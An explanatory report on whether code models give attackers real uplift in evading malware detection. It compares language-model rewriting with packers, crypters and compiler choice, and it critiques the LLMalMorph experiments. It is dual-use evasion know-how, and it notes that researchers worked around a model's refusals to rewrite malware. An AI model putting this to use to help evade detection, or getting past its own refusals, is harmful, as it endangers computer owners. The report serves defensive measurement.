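# How much code models help attackers evade malware detection

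## How malware is detected and what counts as help from a model

Malware is software written or altered to harm a computer's owner, for example by stealing files or encrypting them for ransom. Security companies sell products that try to recognise and stop malware, and attackers have been changing their programs to evade those products for more than three decades. Attackers can now also use code models, which are language models that write or edit programs, whether or not they are specialised for code. A code model can rewrite an existing malicious program so that it looks different, or write a new one. How much this helps depends on which of a computer's defences the program gets past and how far the attacker would have got with ordinary tools.

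### Judging a file before it runs

Static detection means judging a file by its contents without running it. The oldest form uses signatures, which are distinctive features recorded from known malicious files, such as a fingerprint computed from the whole file or a sequence of bytes that rarely appears elsewhere. The scanner compares each new file with its list of signatures. A whole-file fingerprint matches only exact copies, while a well-chosen byte sequence can match a whole family of related programs. Either way, someone must have already seen the malware or a close relative of it. NIST, the US standards institute, noted in its 2013 guide to malware incidents that antivirus products look mainly for traits of known malware, so they work well against known threats and less well against custom-made ones.

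To catch malware that nobody has catalogued, vendors add heuristics (general rules about suspicious traits) and trained classifiers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) provides a public collection of 3.2 million files for training and testing such classifiers. Its software turns each file into a row of up to 2,568 numbers that describe its size, headers, text and mix of bytes. The classifier learns from labelled examples which patterns go with malware, then scores each new file. The operator chooses the score that triggers an alarm, and a lower threshold catches more malware but causes more false alarms.

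A basic classifier caught 94.48% of the malware in the test set when its threshold was set so that 1% of harmless files triggered an alarm. At that rate, a computer with 100,000 harmless files would have 1,000 false alarms. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* limits certified products to a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. A detection rate is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a scanner that flagged every file would catch 100% of the malware.

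Joyce and colleagues also gathered 6,315 malicious files that no engine flagged at first, but that at least five unrelated engines flagged when scanned again 30 or more days later. Their classifier was also less accurate on these files. Given a random pair of one malicious and one harmless file, it rated the harmless file as more likely to be malicious about 0.3% of the time for ordinary malware and about 4.6% of the time for the initially missed files. It was also more accurate on new versions of known malware families than on families absent from its training data. Rewriting a known program and writing a new one may therefore pose quite different problems for a detector.

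### Judging a program by what it does

Behavioural detection watches a program run, either in a sandbox (an isolated test environment) or on a real machine. Researchers often call this dynamic analysis, the term used in the survey *Large Language Model (LLM) for Software Security* (Jelodar, Bai and colleagues, 2025). It is useful because an attacker can change how a program looks far more freely than what it does. Ransomware, for example, must still encrypt data.

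Companies often also install endpoint detection and response (EDR), which monitors a computer continuously and can block or isolate what looks malicious. EDR can connect events that look harmless individually, such as a document opening a script that then contacts an unfamiliar server. Many products, including home antivirus, also check the vendor's servers for newer signatures and records of a file's reputation.

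A file that passes the static scan can still be caught at several later stages. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), AV-Comparatives tested 20 consumer products against 10,000 malware samples in March 2026. The products detected 91.2% of the samples on average when scanning offline and 96.8% with an internet connection. The testers then ran the samples the scans had missed, and by the end the average product had stopped 99.79%. About 320 of the 10,000 samples therefore got past the average product's scans, and about 21 made changes that it neither prevented nor reversed.

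Those figures probably overstate how well the products detect brand-new malware. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting samples about a month before the test, which gave vendors time to learn about them. But the laboratory also threw out some samples that every product detected, which lowered the measured detection rates. The test covered home products, so it doesn't directly measure how well EDR works in a company.

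Behavioural detection also has weaknesses. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) reports that detectors trained on sandbox recordings perform much worse on real computers. Training them on data from real computers helped, but they still fell far short of what earlier evaluations had suggested. An experimenter therefore has to run a file that passes static detection to find out whether behavioural detection catches it.

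### What a multi-engine scanner measures

Testing files against full antivirus products is slow. According to Virus Bulletin's FAQs, the closer a test comes to a real infection, the more resources each case takes, so a laboratory can test far fewer cases. Researchers who need faster results use a multi-engine scanner, a service that passes one file through dozens of antivirus engines. The best known is VirusTotal, which, according to its *How it works* page, uses more than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklist services and shows the verdict of each.

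The result is a score such as "30 of 70". People call this a detection rate, but they also use that term for the share of many files that a single detector flags. One rate can change without the other. A change to one file might fool 20 engines without affecting whether the product on the victim's computer detects it, and that product is usually the only one that matters to the victim.

The engines on such a service also differ from the products people install, so a low score doesn't mean the malware would have been allowed to run. Virus Bulletin's *Low VirusTotal detection rates for new malware, do they matter?* (2015) points out that VirusTotal used command-line versions, which lack many of the other checks used in practice. A mail filter, for instance, considers the sender's reputation as well as the attachment. The scanned file is also often only a wrapper around the harmful part, which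 a product on a real computer may stop when it emerges.

Evidence is split on whether VirusTotal scores understate what desktop antivirus products detect, so a score can't be treated as a lower bound. *A Comparative Analysis of VirusTotal and Desktop Antivirus Detection Capabilities* (2022) found that the engines on VirusTotal generally detect less than their desktop counterparts, mainly because they lack cloud-based detection. But in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, Zhu, Shi and colleagues found that 25 of the 36 vendors with both versions caught a larger share of malware on VirusTotal. Their main comparison kept the desktop products offline and only had them scan the files. Connecting the products to the internet narrowed the gap but didn't close it. The sample was also narrow, with 120 obfuscated versions of four ransomware programs.

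The service's documentation makes both results believable. VirusTotal explains that vendors very often configure their engines specially for it, with stronger heuristics, cloud interaction or signatures that are still being tested. A score can overstate or understate the chance that a file is infected, and no fixed correction converts one into the other. VirusTotal has objected to people using the service to compare antivirus products, which it was not designed for.

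Verdicts also change over time. Zhu and colleagues had 65 engines scan 14,423 files every day for more than a year. Over half of all verdict changes reversed the next day, and fewer than one file in ten went the whole period without any engine changing its verdict. Groups of engines also changed verdicts together, so ten extra flags may amount to far fewer than ten independent detections. Yet of the 115 academic papers using VirusTotal that the team surveyed, 104 relied on a single snapshot. Submitting a file can also affect later results, since VirusTotal shares submissions with security companies, which use them to improve their products.

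The score still has some value. If a rewritten file consistently draws far fewer flags than the original over several days, with the original rescanned alongside it, then something about its static appearance has changed. This result concerns only static detection, so it doesn't show that the malware evades antivirus software in general.

### Packers, obfuscators and malware that changes its form

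Attackers have long had tools for changing how a program looks. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and adds a routine that restores it when it runs. MITRE's *Obfuscated Files or Information*, part of a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, notes that packing changes a file's signature and that the original code usually reappears in memory. An obfuscator scrambles or encodes a program to make it harder to analyse. A crypter is usually a tool that encrypts malware to hide it from scanners, though the term overlaps with packer. Legitimate software companies also pack and obfuscate their programs, often to protect them from copying, so a scanner can't treat every packed file as malicious.

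According to Virus Bulletin, repackaging may give one piece of malware a million forms, but a product that misses a new form in its static scan may still recognise the program once it unpacks itself in memory.

Two older terms describe malware that changes from copy to copy. Polymorphic malware changes its outer appearance, typically by encrypting the same inner program differently each time and varying the routine that decrypts it, as the 1260 virus did in 1990. Metamorphic malware, such as the Simile virus of 2002, rewrites its own code so that even the inner program differs between copies. This difference matters for detection because polymorphic malware eventually exposes the same code in memory, while metamorphic malware does not have to.

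Writers use "polymorphic" and "metamorphic" loosely, however. MITRE treats the two words as synonyms, while the US government's security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *SI-3*, define polymorphic code as code that changes signatures when it replicates. Hortea, Varlese and colleagues (2026), in *The Infinite Mutation Engine?*, explain the traditional distinction but then use "polymorphism" for any variety in the programs a language model produces, while acknowledging that some of it is closer to metamorphism. A code model that rewrites source code resembles a metamorphic engine, but the rewriting can happen on the attacker's side, so the program that reaches the victim doesn't have to contain the engine.

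### Uplift and the baseline

If attackers could already change a program's appearance in 1990, a demonstration that a code model can do it too leaves the main question open. What matters is the difference the model makes, or uplift:

uplift = result with the model − result at the baseline

A model's help is the difference between what an attacker achieves with it and a baseline, which is what the same attacker could achieve without it, using the best other tools available. This difference is meaningful only if both results use the same measure and the same detector.

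An invented example shows how much the choice of baseline matters. An attacker has 1,000 malicious files, and a static scanner flags 900 of them when they are unmodified. The scanner flags 450 if the attacker runs the files through an ordinary packer, and 400 if a code model rewrites the originals instead. Suppose also that a behavioural layer stops nine in ten of the files that get past the scanner.

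| Files (1,000 in each group) | Flagged by static scanner | Past the scanner | Past both layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 900 | 100 | 10 |
| Conventionally packed | 450 | 550 | 55 |
| Rewritten by the model | 400 | 600 | 60 |

The model's uplift is 5 percentage points, because it cuts detection to 40% and attackers could already cut it to 45% with the packer. An experiment that left out the packed files would have compared the model only with the untouched files, 90% of which are detected. It would have reported an uplift of 50 points, with six times as many files getting through.

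A percentage point is the difference between two percentages, while a change in per cent is relative to the starting figure. If detection falls from 45% to 40%, it falls by 5 percentage points, or about 11 per cent. The share of files that get through then rises from 55% to 60%, which is also 5 percentage points but about 9 per cent. The change in percentage points is the same size whether one counts the files detected or the files missed.

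In the last column, the uplift falls further, to 5 files in 1,000, or half a percentage point. This assumes that the behavioural layer catches packed and rewritten files at the same rate, which a real experiment would need to check. It also assumes functionality preservation, meaning that every variant still does what the original did. Rewriting can break a program, and a broken program is easy to get past a scanner because there may be nothing harmful left in it. If 100 of the model's 600 successes no longer ran and the packer had broken none, the attacker would have 500 usable files instead of 550. Uplift against the static scanner would then be minus 5 points instead of plus 5, so broken files can change the sign of a result as well as its size.

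A model might reduce an attacker's costs as well as improve the chance of evading a detector. Hortea and colleagues had a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.6, generate working test programs that imitated data theft, at a cost of $0.41 to $0.73 each. However, a single static signature matched every variant, and the study did not test behavioural detection. Producing many variants cheaply therefore doesn't mean that they evade detection. Showing that the model saves attackers money would also require comparing its price with that of getting the same result from a conventional tool.

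Producing variants quickly can help an attacker even when each variant is no better hidden than a packed file. Vendors learn to detect files they first miss, as the later verdicts on Joyce and colleagues' files show, so an attacker who replaces variants faster than vendors learn to recognise them evades detection for longer. But attackers can already produce variants quickly without a model, because repackaging is easy to automate.

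A model may also increase the number of people able to evade detection, and how much it helps each person depends on what they could do without it. An expert who builds packers may gain almost nothing from a model that lets a beginner produce a first working variant. This matters for capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a developer's safety framework requires stronger safeguards, because a model can increase the number of capable attackers without making the best of them any better. Measuring that increase requires a trial with beginners, some of whom work without the model. An experiment in which security researchers operate the model can't measure it.

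## What attackers can do without AI

An attacker without a code model can still pack a program, pay a service to encrypt it, use software to edit it until a classifier no longer flags it, or rebuild it with an unusual compiler. Researchers have measured most of these methods, but rarely against the same detectors, so the baseline is a range of results.

### How common packing is

Most malware is packed, and so is much legitimate software. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) examined files a security vendor collected from customers worldwide between 2015 and 2018. About 75% of the malicious files and up to 50% of the harmless ones were packed, and the researchers consider both figures lower bounds. They also cite a study of 3 million web downloads from 2014, which found known packers on 58% of the malicious files and 54% of the harmless ones. More than half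 of the 69 packers in that study were used on both kinds of file.

*Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification* (Dambra, Han and colleagues, 2023) found much less packing, on 22% of 67,000 malware samples from 2021 and 2022. Much of the gap may come from how the study counted. Its tools recognised off-the-shelf packers by known traces, and such tools can miss the custom packers that malware authors often prefer. The study also took exactly 100 samples from each of 670 malware families, so constant repacking did not give a family more weight.

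Attackers were also producing variants in large numbers before code models could have been much use to them. Dambra and colleagues cite figures from the AV-TEST Institute and Kaspersky, which each registered more than 400,000 new malicious programs a day in 2022. Some of this volume consists of repacked copies that behave identically to earlier files, a point Aghakhani and colleagues made about the 680,000 new samples a day that VirusTotal was then analysing.

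### How packing affects static classifiers

Aghakhani and colleagues tested the effect of packing. They started with 50,724 programs, some malicious and some harmless, and made another 341,444 by running those programs through widely used packers. Then they trained classifiers on different mixtures of the files.

A classifier trained on packed malware and unpacked harmless programs learned to recognise packing and raised many false alarms on packed harmless programs. In another test, the harmless training files were packed with one group of packers and the malware with a different group. The resulting classifier labelled each file by its packer, regardless of the file's contents.

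Adding more packed harmless programs to the training set kept both kinds of error fairly low. Packers often leave traces of the original program that a classifier can learn from, though these traces may have nothing to do with malicious behaviour. But the errors stayed low only for packers included in the training set. A classifier trained on every packer in the laboratory collection still missed 41.98% of the packed malware in the real-world collection. When the researchers encrypted entire programs with their own packer, the classifier could not tell the malicious ones from the harmless ones.

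The 42% figure is useful for the baseline because real attackers often use packers that a vendor has not seen before. However, it applies to a research classifier working without the other defences of a full product.

Using a well-known packer can also make a program more conspicuous. The same team took 613 harmless programs from a new installation of Windows 10, packed them with a commercial packer and submitted them to VirusTotal. More than ten engines flagged 564 of them. All six of the machine-learning engines the team studied on VirusTotal had apparently learned to treat packing as a sign of malware. An experiment that compares a code model only with a well-known packer is therefore an easier test than one that includes a custom packer.

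Dambra and colleagues found no correlation between packing and their classifiers' accuracy. This fits with the earlier results because most of the packers they identified were familiar ones. Their tools could only identify packers with known traces, and the classifiers had files packed with them to learn from.

More recent work suggests that static classifiers still depend heavily on how a file was built or packaged. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, trained a classifier on six mixtures of 8,792 files each, in which the share of harmless files that were packed rose from none to all. They then fitted a simple decision tree to imitate the classifier and inspected the features that mattered most to it. About 85–90% of those features had no connection with malicious behaviour, and were mostly traces of packing, file metadata and fragments of text. If a classifier relies on such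 features, changing them can alter its verdict without altering what the program does.

### Software that edits a file until it passes

Researchers have built automated tools to evade malware detection, many of which use no language model. Such a tool changes a malicious file in ways meant to preserve its behaviour, submits it to a detector, and tries again if the detector still flags it.

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) ran five of these tools on real malware to create two public collections. A widely used research classifier, trained on data from 2018, missed 98.35% of the 44,347 altered files in the first collection and 92.20% of the 33,596 in the second.

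These figures overstate what the tools achieved, because the classifier had missed many of the files before anyone changed them. It detected only 42.1% of the original malware used to make the first collection and 73.4% of that used to make the second. Editing therefore raised the share of missed files by roughly 40 percentage points in the first collection and 66 in the second. Even those gains are somewhat inflated, because the researchers kept the best result from several tools for each file and left out files for which every tool had failed.

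Success against a research classifier is also a poor predictor of success against commercial products. Košťál and Jureček review earlier tests by the tools' own developers, and the results vary widely. One tool evaded the research classifier 53.84% of the time but commercial engines on VirusTotal only 2.31% of the time on average. Another tool's developers reported evasion rates of 92.63% and 98.52% against two commercial products.

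One of those earlier tests compared a tool that had learned which changes to make with changes chosen at random. The tool cut the median number of engines flagging a file from 54 of 65 to 26, while random changes cut it to 16. Without the random control, the tool's result would have looked like evidence that learning helped. An experiment with a code model needs the same control, since detections may fall after rewriting simply because the file changed.

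### Evasion as a paid service

An attacker who can't build a custom packer can pay for a crypting service. The US Justice Department defines crypting as the use of software to make malware hard for antivirus programs to detect. On 27 May 2025, the department seized four domains and a server that supported one such service, working with authorities in the Netherlands, Finland and several other countries (The Hacker News, 2025).

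One of the seized sites was AVCheck, which CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025) describes as a large-scale service for checking whether antivirus tools would detect a piece of malware. VirusTotal offers free scans, but it keeps every file and shares submissions with security companies, so an attacker who tests malware there may expose it. That gave criminals a good reason to pay for AVCheck, which heise online's *Operation Endgame* describes as discreet. Investigators took out trial subscriptions before they seized the sites, and they found links to known ransomware groups.

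Customers who pay for crypting and private checking can repeat much the same steps that the academic tools automate: change the file, see whether products detect it, and change it again. *Packed Malware Detection Using Grayscale Binary-to-Image Representations* (2025) describes operators who keep control of their packing software, continually update its evasion techniques, and sell access by subscription or per use.

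A beginner's baseline therefore includes any evasion they can buy. A code model could still help someone who has no money or criminal contacts, or who doesn't trust the sellers. Subscription prices alone aren't enough to compare the costs, because a cheap service whose files security vendors recognise within hours may cost more per successful infection than an expensive one.

### The same malware in 39 languages

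Attackers can also make old malware look new by rewriting it in another language or using a different compiler. A compiler translates a programmer's code into instructions a computer can run, and two compilers may produce very different files from programs that do the same thing.

In *Coding Malware in Fancy Programming Languages for Fun and Profit*, Apostolopoulos, Koutsokostas and colleagues (2025) measured how much the choice of programming language and compiler affects detection. They used two simple, well-known malicious payloads. One runs a system command that gives an outsider remote control of the computer, and the other loads a short piece of machine code into memory and runs it. The team wrote both in 39 programming languages and built them with 50 compilers or packagers (tools that bundle a script into a standalone program), which made 100 samples. They submitted all 100 to VirusTotal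 without obfuscating any of them.

| Result on VirusTotal | First payload | Second payload |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | 50 | 50 |
| Samples with no detections | 13 | 2 |
| Samples with very few detections | 19 | 11 |
| Overall detection rate across engines | 6% | 21.7% |
| Most detections for one sample | 26 of 68 engines | 51 of 73 engines |

For the first payload, 32 of the 50 samples had zero to four detections. Some of the samples still had none after more than a year on VirusTotal, even when the team had them rescanned.

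The choice of compiler affected detection even within a single language. In one language, the second payload drew 21 detections with one compiler and 51 with another, though a similar number of engines scanned each build. A combination of language and compiler that hid one payload did not necessarily hide the other. The combination that drew the most detections for the first payload, 26, drew only two for the second. The results therefore don't rank languages by stealth, since a different payload could reverse the order.

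Real malware shows a similar pattern. The team looked up 399,043 malicious Windows programs and found that detection rates varied widely with the language and compiler, and tended to be lower for less common ones. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because groups that choose unusual languages may also be better at avoiding detection in other ways. Attackers know about the method. Several ransomware groups have moved their programs to new languages, and one espionage group tried versions in different languages on its targets' machines until one ran.

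The experiment has limits too. Both payloads were tiny, and complete malware gives engines more to recognise. The team tested only static detection, and they point out that an attacker who gets past it usually still faces behavioural checks. Some detections were generic warnings of a kind that harmless programs often trigger. The team didn't test harmless programs built with the same 50 tools, so it is unclear how many detections were responses to the payload and how many to an unfamiliar compiler.

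Apostolopoulos and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that language models could make this method easier by translating malware into a programming language the attacker doesn't know. If they are right, the model would help by saving the attacker from learning the language. The lower detection rate would come from the language and compiler, so a programmer who already knew the language could get it without a model.

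### Why new code often scores low

The results in 39 languages can be explained by differences in how compilers store text, arrange functions and add supporting code. The samples for the second payload all did the same job, yet the number of functions in them ranged from 6 to 81,793. A signature based on one version may match nothing in another. In some samples, the team's own search script could not confidently find the malicious machine code, although nobody had tried to hide it. Most of those samples also had low detection rates.

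Any newly written program has a similar advantage, because no vendor has a signature for it and a classifier may have been trained on few files like it.

In a small test reported in *Impact of ChatGPT Assisted Polymorphic Malware on Antivirus Detection*, Huang, Pa Pa and colleagues (2024) submitted four programs with typical malicious functions to VirusTotal before having ChatGPT rewrite them. Each program was less than 100 lines long. The worm was detected by 38 of 72 engines, but only 6 detected the program imitating ransomware, 12 the one imitating a keylogger, and 7 the one imitating malware that runs inside another program's memory.

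The advantage can also fade quickly. When the team first uploaded a batch of ChatGPT's variants, no more than about ten engines flagged any variant. About three months later, 35 to 40 engines flagged most of the worm variants, and detections had risen for most of the others. A second batch, which the team had held back, drew more detections on its first upload than the first batch had. Vendors had apparently learned enough from the first batch to recognise similar variants they had not seen before.

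A low detection score for malware that a model has just written is therefore weak evidence that the model is good at evasion. If 8 of 72 engines flag such a program, it scores about the same as three of these four originals. A fair test would compare it with a new program that a person wrote for the same purpose, built with the same compiler and scanned on the same day.

### How EDR fares against conventional attacks

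These measurements all concern static detection, but companies also rely on EDR, which attackers were getting past before code models could help them much. Karantzas and Patsakis tested EDR and other endpoint protection products with four kinds of attack in *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2021). They described it as the first systematic assessment of its kind in the scientific literature, and argued that an attacker had multiple ways to succeed without raising suspicion. Patsakis also co-wrote the programming-languages study, which cites this earlier work to dispute vendors' claims that EDR is a complete solution.

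The test shows that skilled people could defeat EDR with conventional methods at the time. Vendors have updated their products many times since 2021, so the results can't serve as a baseline for a model tested against today's products.

Vendors' own announcements are more favorable. MITRE has run public evaluations that test security products against imitations of attacks by known groups, and *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (2024) cites one vendor's announcement of 100% detection coverage in the third round. That result doesn't show how the product would handle an unfamiliar attack, because the evaluation used methods that MITRE had already documented.

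In the newer AV-Comparatives test of March 2026, the average consumer product stopped nearly all the malware. That test used a large collection of malware already in circulation, while Karantzas and Patsakis carefully prepared a few attacks and tried them on different products. Neither test involved a code model, so the difference in results suggests that the baseline without AI can vary widely with the attacker's skill and the choice of attack.

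### Models and ordinary tools on the same files

It is hard to find studies that test a model and a good packer or obfuscator on the same malicious files against the same detectors, so the main question, how much more a model helps attackers than existing tools do, is largely untested.

In *Now You See Me, Now You Don't*, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, used a language model to rewrite malicious JavaScript, the programming language used in most web pages. The company's own classifier then judged 88% of a few hundred samples to be harmless. The researchers also compared the model's scripts with the output of a popular obfuscator, but only by the randomness of the text, and found that the model's scripts were closer to the originals. They gave no detection rates for the obfuscator, so the study doesn't show which method evades detection better.

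Unit 42 argues that this natural look makes the model's scripts harder to detect, and that defenders can easily recognise scripts from a well-known obfuscator. The second point is plausible, given how engines respond to well-known packers. But how random a script looks is at best an indirect measure of how well it evades detection. The phishing script in Unit 42's example drew 13 detections on VirusTotal before the model changed it, so ordinary-looking text isn't enough to hide a script.

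Some of Unit 42's 88% may also come from the classifier's feedback rather than from the model. At each step, Unit 42's software used the classifier's score to choose among several rewritten versions. The tools in Košťál and Jureček's study also learn from a detector's responses, but without a language model. A fair test would give the ordinary obfuscator the same feedback.

Tran, Dahle and colleagues (2026), in *Defending FCG-Based Malware Detectors Against Metamorphic Android Variants via LLM-Powered Code Refactoring*, offer a different partial comparison. They trained a classifier to sort Android apps into families by which parts of the program call which others. Its accuracy was about 94.7% on apps similar to its training data, 57.7% on a set of real apps that differed from that data, and 34% on 100 unfamiliar apps that a small language model had rewritten.

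The classifier's performance fell by 37 percentage points with ordinary variation among real apps and by about 61 with the model's rewriting. This suggests that rewriting hurts the classifier more than ordinary variation does, but the two sets contained different apps, and neither test showed what effect an obfuscator would have had. Putting an app in the wrong family is also different from declaring it harmless. The researchers never compiled or ran the rewritten apps, so some might not have worked.

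*LLMalMorph* (Akil, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares detection rates for variants made by a language model and by another automated tool, but for only four malware samples.

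## Experiments in which models rewrite existing malware

That four-sample comparison is a small part of *LLMalMorph*, by its own account the first extensive study of a language model modifying malware source code. *LLMalMorph* used a model to rewrite ten real Windows malware programs piece by piece, producing 618 variants. On VirusTotal, 449 of the variants (73%) had a lower detection rate than the program they came from. That percentage alone is a poor measure of evasion, because it counts drops of any size and includes variants that no longer worked.

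### Rewriting ten programs one function at a time

The researchers took the source code from public collections. The programs included information stealers, ransomware and a program that attacks shop payment terminals. They ranged from 230 lines of code to 8,031 lines spread over 35 files. The researchers used Codestral, an openly available 2024 model with 22 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, and a rough guide to its size). They ran it on their own server and gave it no extra training.

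Models of that generation were bad at making edits across many files, so the researchers' software gave Codestral one function (a named block of code that does one job) at a time. The model also received the declarations the function relied on and an instruction to rewrite the function without changing what it did. The software put the new version back into the program, and a researcher fixed any errors that stopped the program from compiling. Each new variant kept the functions already rewritten and added another. The researchers repeated the process with six sets of instructions.

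The experiment is closer to 60 independent trials than to 618, the number of variants, because neighbouring variants differ by only one function. If the third rewrite causes a detection engine to miss the program, the fourth and fifth variants will probably evade that engine too. Each of the 60 trials pairs a program with a set of instructions, and even these are not fully independent, because they share the same ten programs.

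The researchers wanted malware that at least 60% of engines flagged on VirusTotal or Hybrid Analysis, a similar service. Vendors already knew these programs well, so the programs' detection scores could fall much further than those of a newly written program, which may start with only a few detections.

### How far detection fell

The researchers scanned each variant three times on VirusTotal and averaged the results. The table shows seven of the ten programs. Its last column gives the share of variants scoring below the original that passed a functionality test.

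| Program | Lines of code | Engines flagging the original | Engines flagging the variants, on average | Fall in percentage points | Lower-scoring variants that still worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exeinfector | 230 | 72.0% | 40.7% | 31.3 | 75% |
| RansomWar | 1,377 | 65.7% | 50.3% | 15.5 | 56% |
| HiddenVNC | 4,959 | 76.5% | 64.7% | 11.8 | 75% |
| Dexter | 2,661 | 83.0% | 72.2% | 10.8 | 67% |
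| Fungus | 2,266 | 73.6% | 63.2% | 10.5 | 31% |
| Conti | 8,031 | 65.3% | 63.7% | 1.6 | 20% |
| Babuk | 3,910 | 71.8% | 70.3% | 1.4 | 30% |

Compared with the original programs, the average score of the rewritten variants fell most for the smallest program and by roughly 10 to 15 points for four others. It barely changed for Conti and Babuk, both ransomware, or for Predator, an information stealer.

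At these rates, about 53 of 72 engines would flag the original Fungus and 45 or 46 would flag its average variant, a drop of seven or eight. For Exeinfector, the count falls from about 52 to 29. Detection of one RansomWar variant fell to 28.7%, or about 21 engines. A file that 45 engines flag is not well hidden, though an attacker might get lucky if the victim's computer runs one of the products that missed it.

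On Hybrid Analysis, detection fell by similar amounts for some programs, about 9 points for Fungus and 14 for RansomWar. Some rewrites made detection more likely, with certain versions of Exeinfector reaching 41%, up from 27% for the original. The service sometimes skipped its antivirus engines and relied on other kinds of analysis, which inflated the scores of several programs. The VirusTotal results are therefore more reliable.

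Even random changes to a file can lower detection, so part of each drop in detection may not be due to the model's skill. The main figures in *LLMalMorph* compare the variants with the unmodified originals, but not with randomly changed copies.

### Whether the variants still worked

A Windows program does much of its work through API calls, which are requests to the operating system to open files, start processes or send data. The researchers recorded these calls in a sandbox and compared each lower-scoring variant's calls with the original's. A variant passed if it made at least 96% of the original's calls in the same order, even if it also made extra calls.

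The share that passed ranged from 20% for Conti to 86% for RedPetya, another ransomware program. It was below half for five of the ten programs, and the unweighted average across the ten was 52%. If that average held for all 449 lower-scoring variants, about 230 of them would have kept working. That is 38% of all 618 variants, compared with the 73% that scored lower. The estimate is rough because the programs yielded different numbers of variants.

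For some programs the correction is much larger. Every Fungus variant scored below the original, but only 31% of them passed the functionality test. The paper's summary reports that at least 66% of the lower-scoring variants kept their function in four "representative" samples, but those four have the highest rates of the ten.

The test may fail a variant that an attacker could use, because the variant reaches the same result through different calls. It can also pass a variant that makes every expected call but does the wrong thing with the data. For instance, ransomware might encrypt files correctly but lose the key, which would make it useless for extortion. For Conti and Babuk, the researchers tested only the component that encrypts files.

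Broken variants do not obviously explain why detection fell. If they did, the programs with the largest falls in detection should have the fewest working variants, but the table shows something closer to the opposite. Detection of Conti and Babuk barely changed, although most of their variants broke, while detection of Exeinfector fell the most and most of its variants still worked. Seven programs are too few to settle this, however, and the average detection rates include broken variants, whereas the average for working variants alone would be more relevant to an attacker.

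Even these results required one of the researchers, who had expertise in adversarial malware, to spend 13.67 hours repairing the model's code. That averages about 80 seconds per variant, since usually only the newest function needed attention, or about three and a half minutes for each of the roughly 230 variants that scored lower and still worked. This is little time for someone who can do the work, and the researchers made only the repairs the program needed to compile. They thought an attacker would need to know C or C++, Windows programming and the cryptographic libraries that malware often uses.

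The attacker would also need the malware's source code. People who write their own malware have it, and the code for some older programs has leaked, but a criminal who has only bought or copied a finished program does not have it. A packer works on the finished program, whereas this method needs the source and the rewritten code needs repairs. The model often refused to continue when it recognised malicious code, and the researchers had to work around these refusals. The method therefore looks more useful to a competent programmer who wants new versions of an existing tool than to a beginner.

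### The 91% success rate against a classifier

The abstract of *LLMalMorph* also reports success rates of "up to 91%" against a machine-learning detector. The researchers tested three research classifiers, setting each one's threshold so that about one harmless file in 1,000 would trigger an alarm. Two of the classifiers flagged none of the ten original programs, so they could not show whether rewriting helped malware evade detection. The third, Malgraph, flagged four. All the reported success rates come from testing rewritten versions of those four programs against Malgraph.

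Four programs and six sets of instructions make 24 combinations. In 15 of them, Malgraph still flagged every variant, a success rate of zero. The success rates for the other nine ranged from 11% to 91%, and the unweighted average over all 24 is about 20%.

The 91% evasion rate against Malgraph comes from a single combination for Babuk and matches 10 successes in 11 variants. Because each variant kept the earlier rewrites, those ten successes may result from one or two changes that took the program below Malgraph's threshold and remained in later variants. The rate also counts variants whether or not they worked, and only 30% of Babuk's lower-scoring variants on VirusTotal passed the functionality test. Babuk's average VirusTotal score fell by just 1.4 points across all six sets of instructions, so evading Malgraph was evidently a poor sign that a program would evade commercial engines.

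### The comparison with Malguise

Malguise is another tool that edits a compiled program until a chosen classifier labels it benign, without using a language model. *LLMalMorph* ran it on the four programs that Malgraph had flagged, then scanned the modified programs on VirusTotal.

| Program | Original | Malguise | *LLMalMorph* average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | 73.6% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| Dexter | 83.0% | 78.2% | 72.2% |
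| Conti | 65.3% | 66.7% | 63.7% |
| Babuk | 71.8% | 72.7% | 70.3% |
| Average of the four | 73.4% | 69.8% | 67.3% |

The language model's variants had detection rates on average 6.1 points lower than the untouched originals, but only about 2.4 points lower than Malguise's variants, a difference of fewer than two engines out of 72. The paper reports an average advantage over Malguise of 3.8 points on VirusTotal, but this excludes Fungus, on which Malguise did better. On Hybrid Analysis, the model's variants scored lower than Malguise's for all four programs, by about 2.9 points on average.

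Even the 2.4 points measure uplift imperfectly. Each figure for the model averages dozens of variants, while Malguise supplied one file per program, so chance affects its results more. In addition, Malguise searched for files that would get past Malgraph, and its search did not reward lower VirusTotal scores.

Malguise looks stronger at the task it was built for. Three of its four files got past Malgraph, compared with an average of about 20% across the model's combinations. But some of the model's variants got past Malgraph for every one of the four programs, including Conti, on which Malguise failed. An attacker who needs only one success might prefer the model because it supplies dozens of attempts, though Malguise was not given that many in this test.

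Excluding broken files from the comparison would probably favour Malguise. Ling, Wu and colleagues (2024) introduced the tool in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* and found that more than 91% of its files behaved like the originals. For the four programs in the table, an average of 37% of the model's lower-scoring variants passed the functionality test. The two percentages come from different collections of malware, so the gap between them is only approximate, but it is wide enough that the model's small lead on VirusTotal might disappear if only working files were counted.

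Ling and colleagues also tested Malguise directly against five commercial antivirus products, with success rates from 11% to 75%. So a tool without a language model could already do well against some products, and it needed neither source code nor a programmer to repair its output. The comparison shows at most that Codestral's variants and Malguise's scored about equally well on a multi-engine scanner.

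### Older experiments with GPT-3.5 and JavaScript

In an earlier experiment, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, for 100 rewrites of each of their four test programs. Of the 400 rewrites, 211 compiled and did what the original did. Nearly half failed, even though the programs were far simpler than most of those in *LLMalMorph*.

The researchers checked functionality more directly than by comparing API calls. They confirmed, for example, that the ransomware variants had left encrypted files and that the keyloggers had sent their logs to a server. Many of the successful rewrites differed little from the original code. The keylogger variants had an average textual similarity of 0.96 to the original, where 1 means identical.

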